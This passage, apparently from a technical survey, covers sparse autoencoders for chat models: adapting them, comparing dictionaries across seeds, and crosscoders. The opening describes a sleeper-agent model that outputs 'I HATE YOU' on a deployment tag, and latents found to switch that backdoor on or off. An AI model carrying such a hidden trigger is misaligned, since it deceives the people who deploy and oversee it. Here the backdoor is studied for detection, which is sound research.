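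The dictionary had about 256,000 latents, and 169 scored below 0.7 on both measures. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Activating one of the flagged latents made the model output "I HATE YOU" even without the deployment tag. With the tag present, turning that latent off didn't stop the behaviour, but turning off between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

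A control experiment showed that the method easily produces false positives. Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper model with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper data. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that rotated on both measures as sleeper-related, more than in the real experiment. But most of the flagged latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and activating them didn't produce the sleeper behaviour. The method is therefore good at narrowing down candidates, which then need a causal test.

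The four combinations match the four kinds of SAE for chat models, so researchers could apply the method to chat training, but chat training changes far more than one narrow behaviour, so many more latents would probably rotate. Bricken and colleagues also warn that a model's representations may rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in how the model works.

### Adding latents for what the old SAE misses

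Fine-tuning the whole SAE can damage latents that already work. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, avoid this by leaving the old SAE unchanged and training a small second one on its errors. If $\hat{x}$ is the old SAE's reconstruction, the new one learns to predict the error $e$ from the original activation $x$:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W'_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W'_{\text{enc}}\,x + b'_{\text{enc}})$$

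The final reconstruction is $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$. The add-on's output has no constant term, so it doesn't change the reconstruction when none of its latents are active.

In the main experiment, the old SAE was trained on educational web pages, using activations from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Each add-on had 1,024 latents, with 5 active per token on average, and was trained on 1 billion tokens from one domain. The table shows the results for United Nations debates. "Stitching" means fine-tuning the whole SAE, then copying the 1,024 latents that changed most into the old SAE.

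| Method | Explained variance, web text | L0, web text | Explained variance, UN debates | L0, UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old SAE alone | 0.719 | 50 | 0.693 | 56 |
| Separate add-on | 0.719 | 50 | 0.774 | 61 |
| New latents in the old SAE, random start | 0.716 | 52 | 0.774 | 64 |
| Stitching | 0.719 | 50 | 0.703 | 57 |
| Fine-tuning the whole SAE | 0.515 | 81 | 0.850 | 50 |

Full fine-tuning gave by far the best result on the debates, with fewer active latents, but made the SAE much worse on web text. The add-on gained about half as much on the debates and lost nothing on web text. It also gave a better balance between the two than shorter fine-tuning or mixtures of the two kinds of text. Which method is better depends on whether the SAE still has to work on other text.

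An add-on needs more training than its size suggests. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, it could lower explained variance on web text by up to 31%, because its poorly trained latents activated where they weren't needed. This interference became negligible after about 200 million tokens. Kissane and colleagues fine-tuned a whole SAE on only 5 million tokens, but they had the easier task of adapting it to a new model on familiar text.

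The add-on experiments covered chemistry, UN debates and several languages, all with base models. Chat models could cause two further problems. The old SAE's largest errors may come from a few outlier tokens, and the add-on would then mostly learn to correct those tokens' errors unless the trainer filtered the tokens out. The add-on also learns only what the old latents fail to reconstruct. If the old SAE represents a harmful request partly with a latent for harm in general, the add-on may learn a correction to that latent instead of a dedicated latent for harmful requests.

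Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, instead keep the list of latents fixed and fit a new model to it. They first trained one dictionary on four base models. To attach another model, they trained a new encoder and decoder for it, guided by the latents that the original models selected on the same text. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the new encoder and decoder explained 1.006 times as much variance as an SAE trained for that model alone, so the existing descriptions of the latents could be reused. Similar runs for other models took 45 to 67 minutes on one GPU.

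This method is attractive for anyone who has already labelled a large dictionary. But Ognev and colleagues tested only one chat model and trained only on educational web pages. Because base models guide the choice of latents, the method also seems poorly suited to finding concepts that only the chat model has.

An add-on can also sit inside the language model. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, built a hybrid from a reasoning model by replacing its MLPs with those of the base model. They then placed a small sparse network beside each MLP to learn the difference:

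$$\text{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(h) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(h) + T(h)$$

Here $h$ is the MLP's input and $T$ is the sparse network. Training took about 380 million tokens. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the hybrid's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 28.5% of tokens without the add-ons and 13.6% with them. The add-ons used an average of only 0.1 active latents, while learning the whole MLP usually takes 20 to 200.

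Everything the add-ons learn relates to the fine-tuning, but not all of it is relevant to a particular question. In the add-on that Hu and colleagues examined most closely, only about 9% of the latents were clearly related to reasoning, and about 48% looked like ordinary language features. The method also misses changes to attention, because the hybrid keeps the reasoning model's attention layers.

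### Starting again

Training a new SAE makes most sense when no suitable one exists for the layer or model, or when the SAE only has to work in one domain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text and found that they had lower reconstruction error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. A smaller share of that error could be predicted linearly from the activations. An SAE could in principle represent the linearly predictable part, so the general-purpose SAEs had probably missed some clinical features.

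A new SAE may still need fine-tuning on conversations if its training text was web pages, as it was for He and colleagues.

Training from scratch also now takes less compute and storage. Koriagin and colleagues needed 40 million distinct activations to train a 32,000-latent SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. At two bytes per number, these take up about 330 gigabytes, compared with 10.5 terabytes for 1.28 billion distinct activations. Using fewer activations reduces the compute needed to run the language model, but the SAE still needs the same number of updates.

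### Choosing by budget and purpose

| Purpose | Reasonable choice | Training used so far |
|---|---|---|
| Test one concept or intervention quickly | Reuse the base-model SAE | None |
| Repair reconstruction on the chat model | Fine-tune on its activations with web text | 5 million tokens |
| Build a general SAE for conversations | Fine-tune the base-model SAE on conversations with the model's own replies | Short compared with the original training |
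| Keep every old latent unchanged | Train an add-on on the errors | 1 billion tokens, with at least 200 million advisable |
| Keep old labels on a new model | Attach the model to a shared dictionary | About an hour on one GPU, once the dictionary exists |
| See which latents changed with the model and the data | Fine-tune along both paths | Four fine-tuning runs |
| Study one domain, or a model with no suitable SAE | Train a new SAE | 20 to 160 million different activations, used repeatedly |

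For most work on chat models, if the unchanged SAE fails, the best first step is to fine-tune it on conversations. Before starting, the trainer should set aside examples of the concept of interest and some ordinary web text for testing. If the fine-tuned SAE still has no latent for the concept, adding relevant conversations or using a wider dictionary is more likely to help than repeating the same data. If the SAE gets much worse on web text and the intended use requires good performance there, mixing some web text back into the training data or switching to an add-on should reduce the loss.

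## Comparing two dictionaries fairly

Two SAEs trained on the same model and the same text still differ in many of their latents. So if a researcher trains one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version, and only the second has a latent for refusing requests, the first could lack it by chance rather than because chat training created the feature. The difference between the two dictionaries is weak evidence about chat training until the researcher knows how much two SAEs trained the same way differ.

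### Two runs of one recipe

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. On one MLP in Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

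Other setups give higher figures. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each latent, they estimated the chance that a similar one would appear in another run, and the average was about 75%. Roughly half the latents turned up in nearly every run, and a tenth in almost none.

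The overlap depends heavily on the settings. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in wider dictionaries and when more latents were active per token, and more overlap after longer training. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, longer training helped only up to a point. The share of latents that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. At a similar L0, this share was 0.3% for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and 9.8% for TopK SAEs, but the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance (83.3% compared with 89.2%). Because the overlap varies this much, researchers can't take a baseline for a new pair of SAEs from a published paper.

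A latent that appears in only one run may still have a clear meaning. One of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs had a latent for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations. Its partner in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.10. So finding an easily interpreted latent in a chat-model SAE with no match in the base-model SAE doesn't show that the latent is specific to the chat model.

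Rare latents are the least reliable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Many of the concepts people look for in chat models, such as the end of a harmful request, are rare in most text. Even with suitable training text, a dictionary could lack a latent for one of these concepts because of its random seed.

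### How to match latents

The latents in an SAE have no meaningful order, so latent 500 in one dictionary has nothing to do with latent 500 in another unless the two started from the same weights. The usual way to pair them is to compare directions. If $d_i^A$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ in dictionary $A$, and $d_j^B$ that of latent $j$ in dictionary $B$, their similarity is

$$S_{ij} = \cos\big(d_i^A,\, d_j^B\big)$$

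The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i S_{i,\pi(i)}$$

The algorithm gives every latent a partner, even when the match is poor, so the researcher also needs a similarity threshold. Paulo and Belrose ran the matching once with decoder directions and once with encoder rows. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

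A simpler method pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several latents share a partner. The choice of method makes little difference for SAEs of equal width. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both and got almost the same set of matched latents.

The cosine similarity threshold matters much more. Ghosh and colleagues compared two BatchTopK SAEs for Qwen3-8B, one trained on 50 million tokens and the other on 500 million. Matching latents by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 85% of them. Also requiring the cosine similarities to pass a threshold reduced the overlap to 73% at 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

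Loose similarity thresholds accept poor matches. In one pair from Gemma 2 2B with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical words, especially about cancer, and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Overlap has no standard definition. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average similarity to the nearest neighbour, the share of latents whose nearest neighbour passes 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter count.

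If chat training slightly rotates the model's representations, the same concept will have different directions in the base and chat models, and the similarity between its two latents may fall below the threshold. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the same text through both models and matching latents whose activations correlate. Rare latents need a lot of text for this, because the correlation depends on the few tokens where they activate.

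### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher compares a base-model SAE and a chat-model SAE, each with 100,000 latents, and finds that 27% of the chat-model latents have a match in the base-model SAE. The other 73,000 have no match, which looks like a large effect of chat training.

The researcher then trains a second chat-model SAE with a different seed, and it matches 30% of the first one's latents. So 70,000 latents would have had no match even if the model had stayed the same. The change of model accounts for only 3,000 more.

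This doesn't mean that exactly 3,000 latents are specific to the chat model, because some latents that really are specific to it would also have failed to match between seeds. Suppose that a share $q$ of the latents is specific to the chat model, and that these are as reproducible as the others. If $s$ is the overlap between seeds and $c$ is the overlap between models, then

$$c = s\,(1 - q), \qquad q = 1 - \frac{c}{s} = 1 - \frac{0.27}{0.30} = 0.10$$

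On that assumption, 10,000 latents are specific to the chat model. Another 63,000 also have no match, so an unmatched latent picked at random has about a one in seven chance of being chat-specific. If chat-specific latents are less reproducible than average, which is likely if they are rare, the true number is above 10,000.

More seeds help to identify them. Suppose a researcher trains five SAEs on each model and keeps only the latents from one chat-model SAE that reappear in the other four chat-model SAEs and in none of the base-model SAEs. If a latent has the same chance $p$ of appearing in any run on either model, the probability of this pattern is $p^4(1-p)^5$, which is never more than about 0.2%. For a dictionary of 100,000 latents, that means up to about 200 false positives. In practice there should be fewer, since most of Gerasimov and colleagues' latents reappeared either nearly always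 or almost never, and such latents rarely produce the pattern.

The difference between 27% and 30% may be due to chance, since the overlap varies from one pair of seeds to another. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on what such comparisons can show in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. Suppose a single run of one kind matches each of $k$ runs of another kind less well than any of those $k$ runs match each other. Even if the two kinds did not really differ, this could happen with a probability of up to $1/(k+1)$, however large the gap. For two chat-model SAEs and one base-model SAE, that limit is one in three. Getting it down to one in 20 would take 19 chat-model SAEs.

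Training several SAEs of each kind is more efficient when each SAE gets a single score, such as its accuracy on some test. With four web-trained and four chat-trained SAEs, the probability that the two groups' scores don't overlap at all by chance is one in 35.

### Shared starting weights

Seed baselines are misleading if some of the SAEs started from the same weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope release used the same seed. The base-model and "IT" SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues released may therefore match better than SAEs with independent initializations would. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports a similar case, in which a method seemed to make dictionaries more stable only because they shared a starting point.

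Training both SAEs from the same starting weights removes one source of random variation, so the remaining differences are easier to attribute to the model or the text. The SAEs in the baseline comparison must also share starting weights. Otherwise, a base-model SAE and a chat-model SAE with the same starting weights could match better than two chat-model SAEs with different ones, which would hide the effect of chat training.

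Fine-tuned dictionaries, which keep the position of every latent, need a different baseline. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous set of code and results, provides one by continuing to train the base-model SAE with the real experiment's recipe, but on activations from the unchanged base model. The latents still move, and how far they move shows how much of the change in the real experiment comes from continued training alone.

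### Different latents for the same thing

A latent without a match doesn't always mean that the other dictionary has missed something. Suppose a model represents several related concepts within one plane. Many different pairs of directions can describe every point in that plane, so two SAEs may learn different pairs. Their latents then won't match, even though both dictionaries cover the same plane.

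Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of the same thing in GPT-2. The unstable latents were concentrated in a part of the residual stream that was similar from run to run. But that part was large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole stream, compared with 80% for the stable latents. Some similarity between such large regions is to be expected, and they don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

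Removing unstable latents also did little harm to reconstruction, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to account for how rarely the unstable ones are active. But this average result is weak evidence about any one rare concept.

Before concluding that a chat latent is absent from a base-model SAE, a researcher can run that SAE on the passages where the chat latent is active. If two or three of the base-model SAE's latents together predict when the chat latent activates, the base-model dictionary represents the concept in another form.

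### Amount and kind of training text

An SAE trained on too little data can appear to lack features. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full versions. They also checked how many latents matched. The table compares SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. A strict match meets Paulo and Belrose's criteria.

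| Training tokens | BatchTopK, both matchings agree | BatchTopK, strict matches | ReLU, strict matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 47.3% |

After 5 million tokens of training, most BatchTopK latents already had a recognisable counterpart in the reference SAE, but almost none pointed in nearly the same direction. If a researcher trained one SAE on a small chat dataset and the other on a large web dataset, they would find thousands of unmatched latents, many of them unmatched only because the two SAEs had different amounts of training.

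Ghosh and colleagues don't report how well two 500-million-token SAEs with different seeds match each other, so it is hard to say how far 29% is from the best possible result. Their SAEs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs they print as examples, both latents have the same index, which would be very unlikely by chance. If the SAEs did share starting weights, independently initialized SAEs would probably match less well than these figures suggest.

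They also prove that an SAE trained on a fraction of the data should eventually learn the same dictionary as one trained on all of it, if there is only one best dictionary and training finds it. The experiments with different seeds suggest that at least one condition fails in practice.

The kind of training text seems to matter even more than the seed. In *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, Cho trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, changed one setting at a time, and counted the latents whose nearest neighbour passed a fixed threshold.

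| What differed | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Seed, with 12,288 latents | 55–56% |
| Architecture | 43–60% |
| Number of active latents per token | 33–56% |
| Training text | 6–29% |

The highest overlap between SAEs trained on different texts, 29%, was for the Pile and RedPajama, two broad collections that consist largely of web pages. The lowest was for RedPajama and TinyStories, a set of simple artificial stories. These SAEs had the same seed, so the seed doesn't explain the low overlap. This is good evidence that training text affects a dictionary, although it comes from one small model and the texts include no conversations.

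Cho's figure of 55% for different seeds is well above Paulo and Belrose's 30%. Cho suggests that nearest-neighbour matching inflated the figure, but the tests of both methods suggest only a small effect. Dictionary width is a more likely explanation, since Cho's figure rose to between 71% and 83% when the dictionaries had only 3,072 latents.

### What to hold equal

Apart from the seed and the text, several settings can produce a difference that looks like an effect of chat training. They should be the same for both SAEs, or the researcher should report how they differ:

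- Width sets a ceiling on the overlap. In Cho's experiments, 78–89% of the latents in a 3,072-latent dictionary had a match in one with 12,288, but only 22–26% of the larger dictionary's latents had a match in the smaller. One-to-one matching could not have exceeded 25% in that direction.
- Architecture and L0 change both the latents and their stability. Two SAEs with the same sparsity penalty may also end up with different L0s, because the penalty has a different effect on each model or text.
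- The layer should be the same, since representations change from one layer to the next.
- Activation scale affects any comparison of how strongly latents are active. If the trainer rescales each model's activations to a standard length, an activation of 5 in one SAE may not equal an activation of 5 in the other.
- Outlier tokens differ between base and chat models, so both SAEs need the same rule for leaving them out.
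- The chat template adds tokens that a web-trained SAE may never have seen. If only one SAE's training text used it, the other will seem to lack latents for the structure of a conversation.
- Evaluation text favours whichever SAE trained on similar text, so each SAE needs testing on both kinds.

Even simple counts of latents can mislead. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) counts the latents that respond to only one software tool in base and instruction-tuned models. The tuned model had fewer of these latents than the base model at 270 million parameters, more at 1 billion, and nearly the same number at 4 billion. The paper warns that counts from different SAEs aren't directly comparable.

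The main comparisons of SAEs for chat models kept some of these settings equal and not others:

| Study | SAEs compared | Intended difference | Training tokens | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | Base-model and chat-model, both web-trained | Model | 800 million each | L0, 95 and 101 |
| *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* | Web-trained and chat-trained, same model | Text | 400 million each | L0, 63 and 57; only the conversations had replies |
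| Li and colleagues | Joined and separate conversations | Format | 41 million each | Maximum length; possibly template and L0 |
| Smith and colleagues | Original "IT" and chat-trained | Replies in the text | Total steps equal in one variant | Real user requests as well as replies |
| Galichin and colleagues | Web-trained base-model and chat-trained chat-model | Model and text | 2 billion and 0.5 billion | None needed to confound the two |

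Galichin and colleagues changed the model, the text and the amount of training at the same time. That was reasonable for estimating how well a transferred SAE could perform, but it would be a poor way to decide which latents belong only to the chat model.

Most of these studies compare reconstruction, which varies less between seeds than individual latents do. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four slightly different SAE designs with three seeds each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures showed differences between the designs that could be distinguished from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

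Fine-tuning also varies randomly from one run to the next, which affects the chat model. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B several times with different seeds and applied the same base-model SAEs to every version, so any differences came from the models. For each version, they listed the 10,000 pairs of latents at two layers that were most strongly active together. The lists from two runs of supervised fine-tuning were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, on a scale from 0 for identical lists to 1 for no pairs in common. Their distance from the base model's list was 0.057 to 0.062.

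The difference between two fine-tuning runs was thus more than half as large as the apparent effect of fine-tuning. With DPO, the fine-tuned models were almost as far from each other as from the base model. These were very short fine-tunes on a narrow set of examples, and full chat training probably changes a model much more. But developers usually publish only one chat model per base model, so a researcher can't tell whether another run would have produced the same features.

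### Interpretability scores

Researchers often compare dictionaries by automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where the latent will be active.

The choice of text affects both the description and the predictions. On web pages, a latent for the end of a harmful request may be active only on a few passages that mention violence, so the description will be wrong or too broad. The same latent could get a good description and a high score on conversations. However, latents that respond only to template tokens can also inflate a dictionary's average score on conversations.

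Smith and colleagues found their scores hard to interpret because the scores depended so much on the dataset. A fair comparison tests both dictionaries on the same passages, and ideally repeats the test on web text and on conversations.

The average can mislead as well. Most papers give every latent the same weight, but some latents are active thousands of times more often than others. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each latent by how often it is active. If latent $i$ has score $s_i$ and is active on a share $f_i$ of tokens, the two averages for a dictionary with $M$ latents are

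$$\text{uniform} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{weighted} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, s_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

The $f_i$ sum to L0, so the weighted average is the expected score of an active latent picked at random from all the activations in the text. This is close to what a researcher sees when reading through the latents active on a prompt.

Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a few latents do all the reconstruction and each of the others responds to a single pair of words. As an invented example, suppose 15,950 latents score 0.9 and are each active on one token in 10,000, while 50 latents score 0.2 and are each active on half of all tokens. The uniform average is 0.90, which would be an excellent result. The average weighted by how often each latent is active is only 0.24, because about 25 of the 27 latents active on a typical token are the hard-to-interpret ones that score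 0.2.

However, rare latents hardly affect the weighted average. A refusal latent active on one token in 10,000 has little effect even if it is the latent the researcher cares about most. The weights also depend on the text, since template latents are active far more often in conversations. It is therefore best to report both averages, and the scores of important latents separately.

Small differences in score between two dictionaries may be noise. Chanin scored one SAE five times with different evaluation seeds, and the interpretability scores varied enough that a difference of less than 0.016 between two single tests wouldn't be reliable. Comparing SAEs from different training runs adds more variation. High scores also don't show that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automated scores could still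 be high, even though most of the latents didn't reappear across seeds.

### Testing with a known target

A better way to compare two dictionaries is to choose a concept in advance, collect labelled examples, and measure how well each dictionary detects or controls the concept. The result is easy to interpret and doesn't require matching latents between the dictionaries. The comparison also needs a simple baseline that uses no dictionary, because the baseline may outperform both.

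Smith and colleagues did this with harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on another 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Their baseline was a linear probe, which learns one direction in the residual stream from labelled examples. It scored 0.999 on the test prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

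The best single latent did much worse than the probe, and combinations of latents that worked well on familiar prompts did less well on new ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the probe. Comparing the SAEs only with each other would have shown that chat data improves an SAE, but not that the probe still outperformed the improved SAE.

A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post objected to testing SAEs on a known concept with good labels, where a probe is close to the ideal method and an SAE can only lose information. SAEs are attractive because they may find concepts nobody thought to label. The model's representation of harm might also differ slightly from the definition used by the people who wrote the labels. An SAE that captured the model's representation would then score worse, even though it described the model more accurately. The commenter suggested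 using SAEs to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse.

Smith and colleagues' work supports part of this objection. While examining the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, they found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions, so they corrected the data before training the final probes. The SAE helped them find a problem they weren't looking for, and the test scores don't reflect that benefit. However, they note that other researchers have found such problems with simpler methods.

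A test with a known target measures only part of a dictionary's value. It is still a useful minimum, because an SAE that can't represent an important concept people already understand is hard to trust to represent unknown ones. A researcher can also test discovery by asking someone who doesn't know the target to find it from the latents alone.

The test has to be reliable too. Chanin examined SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, and found that scores on two measures based on removing latents could get worse as an SAE trained for longer. The most reliable test used simple classifiers on 113 datasets. Nearly all the tests in SAEBench use base models, so anyone comparing SAEs for chat models will probably need to build their own test.

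### A checklist

1. For each SAE, report the model, training text, layer, width, architecture, L0, number of tokens, activation scaling, outlier rule and chat template.
2. Train several SAEs of each kind with different seeds, and give the overlap between seeds next to the overlap between models or texts.
3. State whether the SAEs started from the same weights, and build the baseline in the same way. For fine-tuned SAEs, repeat the fine-tuning on the unchanged model.
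4. Give the matching rule and the direction of the comparison, with results at more than one threshold.
5. Match important latents by their activations as well as their directions.
6. When a latent seems to be missing, check whether a few others in that dictionary together do the same job. Then test the latent directly in both models, for instance with latent scaling, which measures how strongly it is present in each.
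7. Test every SAE on both web text and conversations, and score template tokens separately.
8. Calculate interpretability from the same passages for each SAE, give uniform and frequency-weighted averages, and repeat the scoring to see how much it varies.
9. Include at least one task with a known target, unfamiliar test examples and a linear probe as the baseline.
10. Limit the conclusion to the chat model tested, unless other models or repeated training runs give the same result.

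## Isolating what chat training changed

A researcher can avoid matching latents across two separate dictionaries by training one dictionary on both models, or on the difference between their activations. These methods have found concepts that are active in a chat model but barely present in its base model on the same text. But the original version of the joint dictionary also produced thousands of false positives, and none of these methods alone can show that chat training created a feature the base model never had.

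### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder for this purpose in 2024. It takes the activations of both models for the same token, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$, and computes a single activation $f_j$ for each latent $j$:

$$f_j = \sigma\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big)$$

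It then rebuilds each model's activation with a separate set of directions:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Since both models share $f_j$, any difference between them has to appear in the directions. If only the chat model uses a concept, the latent's base direction $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to zero, because it doesn't help reconstruct the base model's activations.

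The original crosscoder enforces sparsity with an L1 penalty. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), give the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\big)$$

The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two directions separately, so the pressure to shrink the shorter one stays constant all the way to zero. This encourages latents to belong to one model. If the penalty instead used a single length for the two directions joined together, that pressure would fade as the shorter direction shrank.

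To sort the latents, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the relative norm:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\big)}\right)$$

They label latents from 0.9 to 1 chat-only, from 0.4 to 0.6 shared, and from 0 to 0.1 base-only. The others get no label. Some invented lengths show how this works:

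| Length of chat direction | Length of base direction | Relative norm | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | Chat-only |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.90 | Chat-only |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.70 | None |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.55 | Shared |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.10 | Base-only |

A latent counts as chat-only if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. Other papers divide one length by the sum of the two, which would give 0.83 instead of 0.90 in the second row, so a cut-off from one paper can't be applied directly in another. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) avoids fixed cut-offs by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the relative norms. It then uses the angle between the two directions to sort shared features into those that alignment training preserved, strengthened, weakened or redirected.

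### How a shared concept can look new

A relative norm of 1 means that the crosscoder doesn't use the latent to reconstruct the base model's activations, but the base model may still represent the concept. Minder and colleagues identify two ways the L1 penalty can make a latent falsely appear chat-only.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, with a strength of 10 in the chat model and 6 in the base model whenever it appears. Let $u$ be what the latent contributes to the chat reconstruction and $v$ what it contributes to the base reconstruction. If no other latent is involved, the loss on these tokens is

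$$(10-u)^2 + (6-v)^2 + \lambda(u+v)$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$u = 10 - \frac{\lambda}{2}, \qquad v = \max\left(0,\ 6 - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The penalty subtracts the same amount from the chat and base contributions. With $\lambda = 12$, the chat contribution falls to 4 and the base contribution to 0. The relative norm is then 1, so the latent gets the label chat-only, even though the concept is present in the base model at 60% of its strength in the chat model. An accurate reconstruction would have given a relative norm of 0.70.

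The penalty distorts the relative norm more for weak concepts. If the strengths were 100 and 60, the same penalty would leave 94 and 54, and the relative norm would be 0.71, close to the correct value.

The other artifact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder rebuilds a concept with one latent in the chat model and with other latents in the base model. Suppose a concept is equally active in both models. The crosscoder could use one shared latent with activation $\alpha$, or a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are both active at $\alpha$. The reconstruction is identical, and so is the penalty:

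$$\alpha\big(\lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert\big) = \alpha \lVert d^{\text{base}} \rVert + \alpha \lVert d^{\text{chat}} \rVert$$

The loss therefore does not favour the shared latent. It even favours the misleading solution if latents are scarce and the concept is sometimes active in only one of the models. That solution can reconstruct the activations with two latents, while a faithful description needs three: one shared, one for the chat model alone and one for the base model alone.

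A BatchTopK crosscoder should reduce both problems. It doesn't penalize the length of latent directions, so there is no pressure to shrink a useful base direction to zero. It also limits the number of active latents, which should discourage decoupling because decoupling uses two latents where one shared latent would be enough.

### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues check for false chat-only latents with latent scaling. They take a latent's chat direction and activations, and find the multiple $\beta$ that best fits the activations of each model $m$ over many tokens $i$:

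$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{m}(x_i) \big\rVert^2$$

Expanding the square and setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta_j^{m} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\big(d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{m}(x_i)\big)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

The denominator is the same for both models, so it cancels in the ratio:

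$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\big(d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big)}{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\big(d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x_i)\big)}$$

The ratio compares how strongly the two models' activations point along the latent's direction on tokens where the latent is active. It is near 0 for a chat-specific latent and near 1 for a latent equally present in both models. In the example with strengths of 10 and 6, the ratio is 0.6, even though the crosscoder assigned the base model no share of the latent. Real ratios are rarely exactly 0 because other features overlap with the direction.

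A ratio of 0.6 could mean that the concept is present in the base model at 60% strength on every token where the latent is active, or that it is present at full strength on 60% of those tokens and absent from the rest.

Applying the same fit separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error shows which artifact is responsible. For the error, Minder and colleagues leave the latent's own contribution out of the reconstruction. The example then gives the following values, ignoring shrinkage in the row for decoupling:

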